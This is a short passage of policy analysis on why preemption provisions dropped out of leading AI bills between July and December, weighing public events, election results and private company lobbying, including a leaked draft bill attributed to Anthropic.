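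Preemption disappeared from the leading bills between July and December, which is harder to explain. In that time, the public learned of several break-ins, employees resigned in protest, advocates attacked two drafts, and Democrats won Congress. Each could have contributed, but no public record shows how much each mattered. Company lobbying probably also explains some of what the bills lack, but much of it happens in private. Anthropic's draft, for example, became public only because somebody leaked it.
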